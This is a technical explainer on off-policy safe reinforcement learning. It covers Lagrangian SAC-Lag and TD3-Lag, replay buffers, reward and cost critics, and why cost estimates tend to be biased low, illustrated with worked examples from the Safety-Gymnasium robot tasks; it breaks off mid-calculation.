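# Learning reward and cost values from replayed data in safe reinforcement learning

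## What problem do safe learners solve, and why reuse old data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which represents harm or danger, and sets a limit on it. Some safe methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, using the same records to estimate how much reward and how much cost an action will lead to. An agent that reuses data needs fewer trials, which matters when the trials themselves can cause harm. But the stored data comes from the agent's earlier behaviour, so it may not show whether the agent's current behaviour stays within the limit.

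### A robot among hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a simulated task called PointGoal1, in which a small robot drives across a flat floor to a goal. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Eight hazard zones are scattered over the floor.

At each step the agent reads the *state*, which consists of the robot's motion sensor readings and a ring of simulated range readings that show where the goal and the hazards are. It then picks an *action*, two numbers that set the drive force and the turning. The *policy* maps states to actions, and in practice is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. The environment then returns a *reward* and a *cost*. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) defines the reward as the distance gained towards the goal plus a bonus on arrival, and describes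 the cost as 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 if not.

The robot loses no reward by driving through a hazard, and the shortest route may well go through one. Ji and colleagues trained an agent for reward alone with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and the agent incurred a cost of 48.2 per episode.

The *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. At the usual value of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

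### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these pieces together. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent must find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

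Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes π could produce, and *d* is the limit. Linear programming finds the best policy for a small problem with a known model (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*). But a robot with continuous sensors and unknown dynamics has to learn one instead.

The limit *d* in the formula applies to discounted cost, but researchers usually state the limit as an undiscounted total for a whole episode, for example 25 over 1,000 steps. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) converts the episode limit to *d* by multiplying it by $(1-\gamma^{T})/(T(1-\gamma))$, where *T* is the episode length. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 25 becomes about 2.5. The conversion assumes that cost is spread evenly across the episode, which is only roughly true for a robot that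 meets a hazard now and then.

To choose between actions, the agent needs to know what each will lead to in the long run. A *Q-function* supplies this: it takes a state and an action and returns the expected discounted total if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A safe learner has two of them,

$$Q_r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

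Suppose the robot is rolling fast towards a hazard it has not yet reached. The immediate cost of pushing forward is 0, but $Q_c$ for that action is high because the robot will probably spend the next dozen steps inside the hazard. Averaging $Q_c$ over the starting states and the policy's actions gives the expected cost in the constraint.

A learner could simply subtract a fixed penalty for cost from the reward, but then somebody has to guess the right weight. The Lagrangian form, which most off-policy safe methods use, leaves the weight open and lets training find it:

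$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-d\big).$$

The multiplier λ sets how much reward each unit of cost cancels. For example, suppose the discounted cost limit is 2.5, a bold policy has reward 10 and cost 4, and a careful policy has reward 7 and cost 2. At λ = 1, the bold policy scores 8.5 and the careful one 7.5. At λ = 2, the scores are 7 and 8, so the careful policy ranks higher. Training raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit, lowers it when the estimate falls below, and improves the policy between these updates.

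### Fresh data and stored data

On-policy learning uses only experience the current policy has just produced. In Ji and colleagues' tests, PPO with a multiplier (PPO-Lag) gathers 20,000 steps, or twenty episodes of PointGoal1. It runs 40 rounds of updates on them, then discards them and gathers new ones.

Off-policy learning also uses data collected by other policies, most often earlier versions of the one being trained. The policy that collected the data is called the *behaviour policy*. The data are stored in a *replay buffer* as transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward, the cost and the next state. Liu and colleagues use a buffer that holds up to a million transitions, a third of the steps in one of their PointGoal1 runs, and draw a batch of 256 from it for every update.

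A learner can reuse old data because each transition records how the environment responded to an action. If a robot pushed forward at a certain spot and ended up in a hazard, that record stays accurate however much the policy changes. The total cost of an episode, however, also depends on every later action, so it goes out of date when the policy that chose those actions changes. An off-policy learner therefore has to estimate long-run totals for the current policy from single old steps, using two learned approximations of the Q-functions, the reward critic and the cost critic.

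In a simulator, throwing data away wastes little except computing time. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to shift from simulators to the real world because some things, including human behaviour, are hard to simulate. Some errors are unacceptable there even during learning. For example, a robot that works with people should never injure them while it explores. Achiam and colleagues describe an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself, the plant or people nearby. Li and colleagues add driving in mixed traffic and healthcare advice. In PointGoal1, a run of 3 million steps is 3,000 full episodes, so even an agent that stayed exactly at a limit of 25 steps inside hazards per episode would spend 75,000 steps inside them over the run. Halving the number of training steps would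 halve that figure.

Even so, most safe methods were on-policy, according to both Li and colleagues and Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest reason is that new episodes show directly whether the current policy stays within the cost limit. The average cost of twenty new episodes is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the current policy's cost, whereas twenty episodes from last week's policy are samples of a different policy's cost.

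Achiam and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they designed CPO, an influential on-policy method that aims to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training. To pick a new policy that satisfies the constraint, CPO has to estimate the candidate's cost before running it, which is notoriously hard to do from another policy's data. They therefore allowed only small changes to the current policy, so that its fresh samples remain a fair guide to the next one. A large buffer filled over hundreds of thousands of steps holds data from older policies that may differ greatly from the current one.

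Wu and colleagues add a reason specific to cost. A reward estimate can be badly off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just under the limit and the estimate is just over, λ rises when it should fall, and the policy then trains with the wrong penalty on cost. Stored data make such errors larger, and plain off-policy methods tend to underestimate cost. This seems enough to explain why researchers put up with the waste for so long.

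### The test tasks

Nearly all the evidence in this field comes from two families of simulated tasks, both usually taken from Safety-Gymnasium. It extends Safety Gym, the suite Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 paper.

The first family is velocity-limited locomotion. A simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged walker, earns reward for moving forward quickly and incurs a cost of 1 on every step when its speed exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues list thresholds from 0.74 for the one-legged hopper to 3.21 for the "half-cheetah". The other family, which includes PointGoal1, is navigation among hazards. Other tasks in this family replace the point robot with a car that is harder to steer, or replace the goals with buttons to press or a box to push. Tasks whose names end in 2 have harder layouts than those ending in 1.

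Episodes normally last 1,000 steps and the usual limit is 25, so the agent may spend up to 2.5% of its time in violation. Liu and colleagues also test limits of 15 and 5. Results from Ji and colleagues show that the same limit means quite different things in the two families.

| Task | PPO, reward only: reward | PPO, reward only: cost | PPO-Lag: reward | PPO-Lag: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.3 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
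| CarGoal1 | 32.6 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| AntVelocity | 5,900 | 944 | 3,222 | 5.4 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 6,312 | 900 | 2,757 | 4.9 |

An ant or walker trained only for reward breaks the speed limit on at least 90% of steps, so cost signals are frequent, and it can always avoid the cost by slowing down. In PointGoal1, the reward-only agent incurs cost far less often, and avoiding it depends on where the hazards are. PPO-Lag stays well below the cost limit on both velocity tasks in the table but exceeds it on PointGoal1, even though it learns on-policy and gives up more than half the reward there.

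Costs from different papers are often not comparable, even when the task names match. Li and colleagues set a lower limit of 10 for navigation, with 400-step episodes, but they also make each simulated time step 2.5 times as long. An episode therefore covers the same simulated time, and the permitted share of steps is again 2.5%. For the velocity tasks, their main text gives a limit of 5 and their appendix gives 25. They also note that Wu and colleagues used the speed itself as the cost in those tasks, instead of the 0-or-1 signal. Descriptions of the hazard cost differ too. Liu and colleagues describe a binary cost, whereas *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes one that grows with how deep the robot is inside the zone. If the second description is right, a cost of 25 is not a count of steps.

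### What a limit on average cost permits

The constraint in a CMDP applies to average cost, so an agent can satisfy it while having many bad episodes. Liu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, the standard off-policy baseline, which combines the soft actor-critic algorithm with a cost critic and a multiplier. Over 500 test episodes on PointGoal1, its cost averaged 21.3, under the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 24.4. If every episode had stayed within the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most about 9 with that average, so some episodes must have gone well over.

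Averages over training runs can hide even more. On the half-cheetah, the same baseline had a mean cost of 195.3 and a standard deviation of 389.3 across five separately trained policies. Four policies with a cost near zero and a fifth with a cost around 975 would produce almost exactly these figures, and in that case none of the five would have a cost close to the mean.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter formulation that requires the expected cost to equal zero, which rules out violations altogether because costs are never negative. Other methods correct each action just before the robot carries it out, some using a model of the robot's dynamics. A designer can also keep the ordinary CMDP and set the limit close to zero. Li and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, with a cost of 10 for a crash or for leaving the road and a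 limit of 0.01 per episode, which would allow one such event in 1,000 drives. At an intersection without traffic lights, their method had 14 such events in 2,000 drives, about seven times the permitted rate. They had chosen the limit partly so that the agent would stay above it during training, but the result shows that setting a small *d* does not guarantee reaching it.

*Test cost* is the cost of the learned policy when researchers evaluate it during or after training, and *training cost* is what the agent incurs while it collects data. Li and colleagues observe that the two are the same for an on-policy method, because the same policy collects the data and is evaluated. An off-policy agent may explore with a riskier policy than its final one, so the two can differ. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that benchmark studies have mostly compared the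 final policy's reward and cost, whereas an earlier proposal was to average the cost over all of training.

Methods can rank differently depending on whether safety is measured during training or in tests afterward. At the same simulated intersection, SAC-Lag had 33 collisions in 2,000 test drives, while another method, which deliberately seeks out promising but uncertain actions, had 18. During training, however, that method had 3,589 unsafe events and SAC-Lag had 1,755. On a real road, the training events would be the first concern. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on this task, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

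## How do stored transitions become reward and cost estimates and a new policy?

In each cycle of SAC-Lag, the agent takes a step and stores it in the replay buffer. The learner then draws a batch of stored steps and uses them to adjust the critics, the policy and the multiplier. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes this standard form and builds a more cautious method on it.

The learner trains four neural networks: the policy, two reward critics and one cost critic. They are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each in Liu and colleagues' default settings. Each critic also has a *target network*, a copy whose weights slowly follow the critic's. The learner also has two adjustable numbers, the multiplier λ and the *entropy weight* α, which controls how random the policy stays.

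### Acting, storing and sampling

In each state, the policy network outputs the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from which the agent draws its action. The agent then adds the transition to the buffer, with a flag marking whether the episode ended there.

Next the learner draws a batch, usually of 256 transitions, and makes an update. Some learners make several updates per step. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) made two for every control step of a real four-legged robot. Once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. Even with only one update per step, a batch size of 256 means that each transition is drawn an average of 256 times before it is replaced, whatever the size of the buffer, compared with PPO-Lag's 40 rounds.

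### Targets for the critics

Suppose one transition in the batch comes from a robot that was driving to its goal through a hazard. It earned a reward of 1 and incurred a cost of 1. To work out what the critics should predict for that state and action, the learner takes the stored next state $s'$, draws an action $a'$ from the current policy there, and computes two targets:

$$y_r = r+\gamma(1-e)\Big[\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_{r,i}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big],\qquad y_c = c+\gamma(1-e)\,\bar Q_c(s',a').$$

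The bars mark the target networks, and $\log\pi(a'|s')$ is the log-probability of the new action under the current policy. The flag $e$ is 1 if the episode truly ended at this step, in which case the targets include only the immediate reward and cost. Ha and colleagues stopped their robot when it fell or came close to the edge of the training area, but they treated only falls as true endings. They kept the future term in the target for stops near the edge because the robot could have kept walking if the floor had been larger.

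Say the two reward critics give 10.0 and 9.6 at the next state, the cost critic gives 4.0, and γ is 0.99. Leaving out the entropy term for the moment, the targets are

$$y_r = 1+0.99\times 9.6 = 10.504,\qquad y_c = 1+0.99\times 4.0 = 4.96 .$$

The learner uses the lower of the two reward estimates because training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only by accident. Two critics that started from different random weights are less likely to both be too high for the same action. SAC-Lag has only one cost critic, so its cost estimates lack this protection, even though the policy update also favours actions with low cost estimates.

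Each critic then moves a little way towards its target. The learner does this by gradient descent on the squared error, averaged over the batch:

$$J(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_{r,i}(s,a)-y_r\big)^2\Big],\qquad J(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the reward critics and the cost critic, and $\mathcal D$ is the buffer. Both reward critics share a target. The learner treats the targets as fixed and adjusts only the predictions.

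Most of each target in the example is itself an estimate, which is called *bootstrapping*. It lets information about a hazard reach the states before it. One step earlier, the robot was still outside the hazard and the cost was 0. If the current policy would again drive in, and the cost critic has learned the value 4.96, the target for that earlier step is 0.99 × 4.96, or about 4.91. Ten steps before the hazard, it would be about 4.5. These values, which no stored transition contains, build up over many updates, one step further back each time. Any error in the cost critic spreads back in the same way.

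The entropy term adds a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring. An action that the policy rarely picks has a low log-probability, so subtracting α times the log-probability raises the action's value. With α at 0.2 and a log-probability of −1, the next-state value in the example rises from 9.6 to 9.8 and the reward target from 10.504 to 10.702. Many versions tune α automatically to keep the policy's average randomness above a set floor, which makes α a second multiplier next to λ, as Ha and colleagues point out. Yang and colleagues advise a low floor, or none, when safety matters, because even a well-trained random policy will sometimes take a costly action. Their version adds the bonus only to the reward critics' targets. The cost critic's target contains only costs, so that the learner can compare the resulting estimate with a limit.

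### Why the old action needs no correction

The learner can evaluate the current policy from an action that an older policy chose. It could not do this directly with whole stored episodes, because the old policy picked every action in them. Each episode would need an *importance weight*, which is the probability of its actions under the current policy divided by their probability under the old one. This weight is a product with one factor per step, so if the current policy is half as likely as the old one to choose each of ten actions, the weight is 1/1,024. Over a thousand steps, such weights are useless in practice because a handful of episodes would carry nearly all the total weight.

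The one-step target avoids the problem. $Q_c(s,a)$ takes the action $a$ as given and follows the current policy only *afterwards*, so how likely any policy was to choose $a$ makes no difference. The equation behind the cost target, which Yang and colleagues write out for discrete states and actions, is

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_c(s',a').$$

The transition probability $p$ belongs to the environment, and π is the current policy. The behaviour policy does not appear. A stored transition supplies the cost and one sample of the next state, and the learner draws the next action from π. The stored action only determines which action's estimates the critics update in the stored state. If the old policy pushed forward in this state 80% of the time and the current policy does so 5% of the time, the targets for pushing forward are still 10.504 and 4.96 and are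 not multiplied by 5/80.

This works only for one-step targets. A target that summed rewards and costs from two consecutive stored steps would depend on the second action, which the old policy chose, so that action would need an importance weight.

Old data still have a large influence because both loss functions average over the buffer. The critics therefore fit states and actions in proportion to how often past policies produced them. With a buffer of a million transitions and one update per step, the oldest data come from a policy that is a million updates out of date. If the early robot drove straight through hazards and the current one passes close to their edges at speed, the critics have many examples of the first behaviour and few of the second. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*, and targets computed without importance weights do not correct it.

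Gaps in the replay buffer matter most at the newly sampled action $a'$. If the buffer has no example of that action near $s'$, which may happen, the network extrapolates $\bar Q_c(s',a')$ from other data, and this unreliable estimate is used directly in the target. An importance weight on the stored action would not correct the estimate.

Nonzero costs can also be scarce in a batch. If the data come from policies that spent 25 of every 1,000 steps inside hazards, a batch of 256 contains about six transitions with a cost of 1. The cost critic learns where the hazards are from those six and the bootstrapped values of their neighbours, whereas the reward critics get some signal from almost every step towards or away from the goal.

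### Changing the policy

The policy update takes only the states from the batch. It ignores the stored actions, rewards and costs, draws a new action in each state and scores it with the critics. The loss is

$$J_\pi(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)-\min_{i=1,2}Q_{r,i}(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the policy network. Minimising it favours actions with high estimated reward, low estimated cost and some randomness. The learner computes how the loss would change if the action moved slightly, for example if the robot steered a little further left, and adjusts the policy's weights in the direction that reduces it. The critics stay fixed during this step.

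To continue the example, suppose the critics have reached their targets for pushing on through the hazard, 10.504 for reward and 4.96 for cost. Turning away has an estimated reward of 9.9 and an estimated cost of 3.0. With λ at 0.5 and the entropy term left out again, the scores are

$$10.504-0.5\times 4.96=8.024,\qquad 9.9-0.5\times 3.0=8.4 .$$

The loss is the negative of the score. Turning away scores higher, so the update shifts the policy toward turning away. The two actions score the same when λ is about 0.31, and pushing on scores higher when λ is lower.

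### Changing the multiplier and the target networks

The multiplier has its own small loss, and a gradient step on it gives a simple rule:

$$J_\lambda=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[d-Q_c(s,a)\big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)]-d\big)\Big).$$

The step size is η, and the maximum keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm. Suppose the average estimated cost over the batch is 4.96 and the discounted limit *d* is 2.5. The estimate is 2.46 over the limit, so with η at 0.01, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.5246.

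In practice, step sizes are often far smaller. Liu and colleagues use 0.00001 for their own method on the velocity tasks, so the same gap would have to persist for 10,000 updates to raise λ by about 0.25. On the navigation tasks, they use a value 20 times smaller. A small step averages out noise in the cost estimate, but it also makes λ reflect how the policy behaved some time ago. Because of the resulting swings, researchers have tried other update rules, including PID control and augmented Lagrangians.

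These formulas average over states from all parts of old episodes, but the constraint limits the cost from the start of an episode. This mismatch is a separate source of error.

Finally, the learner moves each target network slightly towards its critic:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\theta+(1-\tau)\bar\theta .$$

With τ at the usual 0.005, the copy closes half of any gap between it and its critic in about 140 updates. If the learner computed the targets from the critics themselves, every update would also change the targets for the next one, and the estimates could keep raising each other. After the copy is updated, the cycle starts again with the next step in the environment.

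### The deterministic variant

TD3-Lag runs the same cycle on top of TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state instead of a distribution. With no distribution there is no entropy term. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, minimises this policy loss:

$$J_\pi(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[-Q_{r,1}(s,\pi_\phi(s))+\lambda\,Q_c(s,\pi_\phi(s))\big].$$

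This step uses only the first reward critic, but the critic targets still use the lower of the two reward critics' values. The next action in a target comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy, and OmniSafe adds a little random noise to it, clipped to a narrow range. The target therefore depends on a small neighbourhood of actions, so a bad estimate for one action distorts it less. In the hazard example, TD3-Lag would produce the same targets, 10.504 and 4.96, if the noisy action received the same estimates.

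For both algorithms, the library divides the policy loss by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.5, the score of 8.024 becomes about 5.35. Dividing every action's score by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but it keeps the policy's gradients from growing as λ rises.

### Two early versions

*Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) lists two projects, one on walking robots and one on power grids, among the early methods that added a constraint to SAC. Neither matches today's SAC-Lag exactly.

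Ha and colleagues wanted a robot called Minitaur to learn to walk on real floors with little human help. Falls could damage its motors, and standing up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode. Their constraint limited the body's tilt at every time step to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. They trained one critic on reward and another on the safety signal, and combined the two in the policy loss using a weight, λ. They adjusted λ based on the immediate tilt rather than a long-run estimate. In simulation, the method learned to walk with about 40 falls, compared with more than 100 for plain SAC. SAC with a fixed, well-chosen penalty fell even less often, but learning λ avoided a search for the right weight, which could have damaged the robot. Yang and colleagues later described how to extend the approach from a limit at each step to a limit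 on accumulated cost.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, trained an agent on simulated power grids to set voltage regulators, transformers and capacitor banks once an hour. The reward was the negative of energy losses and equipment wear, and the cost was the number of grid nodes whose voltage left the permitted range. On the smallest grid, their off-policy method needed about 10,000 samples to reach stable performance, while CPO, the on-policy method of Achiam and colleagues, needed about 500,000. CPO needed more because it gathered 5,000 new samples for each policy update, so 500,000 samples allowed only about 100 updates, whereas the off-policy method updated after every sample.

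Wang and colleagues trained one set of critics on the reward minus λ times the cost, and a second set on cost alone for adjusting λ. In the hazard example, the first set would learn from a combined reward of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If λ then rises to 0.6, the combined reward for the same stored step drops to 0.4, and those critics' estimates become slightly out of date. Critics trained separately on reward and cost avoid this problem, because a change in λ affects how the policy update weighs the two estimates but not the stored rewards and costs that the critics learn from.

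Their cost estimate also included an entropy term, which they accepted because its weight α was small and the final policy was nearly deterministic. Such a small bonus is harmless in a reward critic, but it makes a cost estimate slightly inaccurate in absolute terms.

### Ranking the actions and measuring the cost

Wu and colleagues argue that a constant error does more harm in the cost critic than in the reward critics, and the hazard example shows why. If every reward estimate in the example were too high by 3, the estimated reward would be 13.504 for pushing on and 12.9 for turning away. The difference between them would not change, so the policy update would be the same.

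Now suppose every cost estimate is too low by 3. The estimated cost is then 1.96 for pushing on and 0 for turning away. At λ = 0.5 the policy update is again unchanged, and turning away still scores 0.376 higher. But the multiplier update now compares 1.96 with the limit of 2.5 and lowers λ, when it should raise λ because the true cost is 4.96. If this continues, λ falls below 0.31 and the policy starts to push on through the hazard, even though the cost critic ranked the two actions correctly.

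Wu and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, the best value of the multiplier λ is infinite if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. Small steps keep λ from jumping between these extremes, but it still rises when the estimate is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The policy ranks actions by reward minus weighted cost, so its choice can depend on the size of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards. Doubling both reward estimates in the example keeps their order, but at λ = 0.5 pushing on then scores 18.528 and turning away 18.3, so the policy switches to pushing on. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar problem, in which systematic estimation errors affected the reward and cost terms unequally and the policy update overemphasised one or the other. Periodically resetting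 the critic and policy networks reduced the errors and improved learning.

A working multiplier λ can partly correct for these errors. If all reward estimates are double their true values, the policy incurs too much cost, λ rises, and at λ = 1 turning away again scores higher. λ cannot correct for errors that differ from place to place, because the same λ applies everywhere, and it rises in response to excess cost only if the cost figure used to update it is roughly correct.

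The SAC-Lag code in OmniSafe takes that figure from the measured cost of recent training episodes instead of from the cost critic, and uses it to adjust λ once a warm-up period is over. The policy then uses the cost critic only to compare the costs of actions, so a constant error in its estimates does no harm. The drawback is that λ again depends on something like on-policy measurement, which is noisy because it uses few episodes.

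Two algorithms therefore go by the name SAC-Lag. Wu and colleagues' argument about absolute accuracy applies to the version that adjusts λ from the cost critic. Liu and colleagues give the formula for that version but ran their SAC-Lag baseline from the OmniSafe code. If their copy adjusted λ as the 2023 code does, the baseline's average cost of 195.3 on the half-cheetah cannot have come from comparing a wrong cost estimate with the limit.

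## Why are the estimates wrong, and in which direction?

Errors in the reward and cost critics have several sources, most of which do not by themselves make estimates consistently too high or too low. The bias comes mainly from training the policy to choose actions with good estimates, because some of those estimates are good only through error. This tends to make reward estimates too high and cost estimates too low, though experiments have found exceptions to both.

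### Four sources of error

A robot with continuous sensors has no finite list of states, so a table can't hold an exact value for every state and action. A neural network has to generalise from the states in its data instead, and it tends to smooth out sharp changes in value. At the edge of a hazard, for example, the true long-run cost may change sharply over a short distance, and smoothing makes the network's estimates too low just inside the edge and too high just outside it.

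Bootstrapping then carries these errors back to earlier states, and distribution shift makes some of them last longer. Where the buffer holds many similar transitions, training on their recorded costs gradually corrects a bad estimate, but there are no such records for an action that no past policy tried. Wu and colleagues treat this as a larger random error, which by itself doesn't make the estimates systematically too high or too low.

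Rare costs are the last source of error. An agent at the usual cost limit leaves only about six costly transitions in a batch, and that number typically varies by about 2.5, so the cost signal fluctuates by around 40%. Wu and colleagues added a safety margin to their cost estimates, which put the estimates above the true cost early in training on the one-legged hopper. The margin did not do this at first on PointButton2, where a robot has to press the right button among moving obstacles. Wu and colleagues attributed this to sparse costs, which are a likely cause.

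### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose a robot can pass a hazard on the left or the right, and both actions have a true long-run cost of 5. The critic's estimate for each is off by exactly 1, up or down with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate is then correct on average. The four possible pairs, (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6), are equally likely, so a learner that always takes the lower estimate gets an average of

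$$\frac{4+4+4+6}{4}=4.5 .$$

That is 0.5 too low, although neither estimate was biased. The learner chose the action because its estimate was low, and low estimates are more likely to be underestimates.

This effect has been known since Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rewards. They studied Q-learning, an algorithm whose target uses the highest estimate at the next state, and showed that errors averaging zero make the target too high. For costs, the learner takes the lowest estimate and the signs reverse. Suppose there are *n* actions with the same true cost, and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The chance that all *n* errors are above some value *x* is $((\varepsilon-x)/2\varepsilon)^n$, and integrating it gives the average of the lowest error:

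$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i e_i\big]=-\varepsilon+\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon-x}{2\varepsilon}\Big)^{n}dx=-\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With errors of up to 1, the bias is −0.33 for two actions and −0.67 for five, and it approaches −1 as the number of actions grows. The target multiplies this bias by γ.

These figures are a worst case, because they assume that all the actions are equally good. If passing on the left costs 5 and passing on the right costs 8, errors of up to 1 can't change which estimate is lower, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many slightly different movements lead to roughly the same place, and close to zero in games, which often offer only a few good moves. The hazard tasks used in safe reinforcement learning are navigation tasks, so their bias is probably close to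 the maximum. However, a network's errors for two similar actions are usually similar, so a robot with continuous steering chooses among far fewer independent errors than actions.

SAC-Lag does not search for the lowest cost estimate in this way. It samples an action from the policy, and the policy changes only gradually. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an argument from the TD3 algorithm to cover this case. Imagine two small policy updates of the same size, one that reduces the estimated cost $\hat Q_c$ as fast as possible and one that does the same for the true cost $Q_c$. Call the resulting policies $\pi_{\text{est}}$ and $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Averaged over states,

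$$\hat Q_c(\pi_{\text{est}})\;\le\;\hat Q_c(\pi_{\text{true}})\;\le\;Q_c(\pi_{\text{true}})\;\le\;Q_c(\pi_{\text{est}}).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each update is the best one for the quantity it reduces. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of $\pi_{\text{true}}$. If it holds, the critic underestimates the cost of the policy the learner ends up with. A critic that starts well above the true cost can stay above it for a while.

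### How a small error grows

Because of bootstrapping, the critic can make the same small error again at every step of the future. Take a policy that incurs a cost of 0.5 on every step, with γ at 0.9. Its true value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Now suppose that choosing low estimates makes the next-state value in every target 0.5 too low, as in the example with two actions. Starting from the correct value, the first target is

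$$0.5+0.9\times(5-0.5)=4.55 .$$

The next one starts from 4.55 and gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.05 = 4.145. After ten rounds the estimate is about 2.07, and it settles where the target equals the estimate:

$$Q=0.5+0.9\,(Q-0.5)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=0.5 .$$

In this example, an error of 0.5 per target removes nine-tenths of the true cost. A constant error of δ in the next-state value shifts the final estimate by γδ/(1 − γ), which is 9δ in this example and 99δ at the usual γ of 0.99. For a policy exactly at the usual limit, with a discounted cost of about 2.5, an error of −0.01 in every target would lower the estimate by 0.99, or about 40%. An error of −0.03 would push the estimate below zero, which is possible because an ordinary network can output negative numbers even though a real cost is never negative.

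Thrun and Schwartz saw growth of this kind in a simulated robot that had five possible movements and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In one of their less successful set-ups, the learned values were often 10 or more above the correct ones, although no correct value could exceed 1. Even with the function approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried. Target networks and other later techniques have made 0.99 workable. Thrun and Schwartz also suggested putting several observed rewards into each target, so that less of it is an estimate. This is easy for on-policy methods, but off-policy methods would have to correct for the old policy's later actions, so SAC-Lag keeps the one-step target and relies heavily on its own estimates.

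In practice, the error would change over time because the agent acts on its estimates. If the learner underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the policy moves towards that action, the agent tries it, and the true cost enters the buffer. The estimate then improves, but only after the agent has incurred the cost, and slowly, because a few new transitions have little effect among a million old ones. If the learner overestimates the cost of a harmless action, the policy avoids it, and the estimate may stay wrong for a long time. However, the policy also seldom picks that action when the learner computes targets, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, cost overestimates spread less to other estimates than underestimates do.

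### The mirror case for reward

The policy favors actions with high reward estimates, so reward errors, unlike cost errors, tend to be overestimates. If both actions in the earlier example have a true reward of 5 and errors of plus or minus 1, the higher estimate averages 5.5. Overestimating an action's reward and underestimating its cost both make the action look more attractive and lead the agent to take more risk.

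SAC and TD3 counter this by using the lower of two reward critics in the target, a technique called the *clipped double critic*. In the example, suppose the four errors (two critics, two actions) are independent. For one action, the lower of the two estimates is 6 only if both critics err upwards, which has a probability of 1/4. At least one of the two actions then gets a 6 with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, and otherwise the best available value is 4. The average is

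$$4+2\times\frac{7}{16}=4.875 .$$

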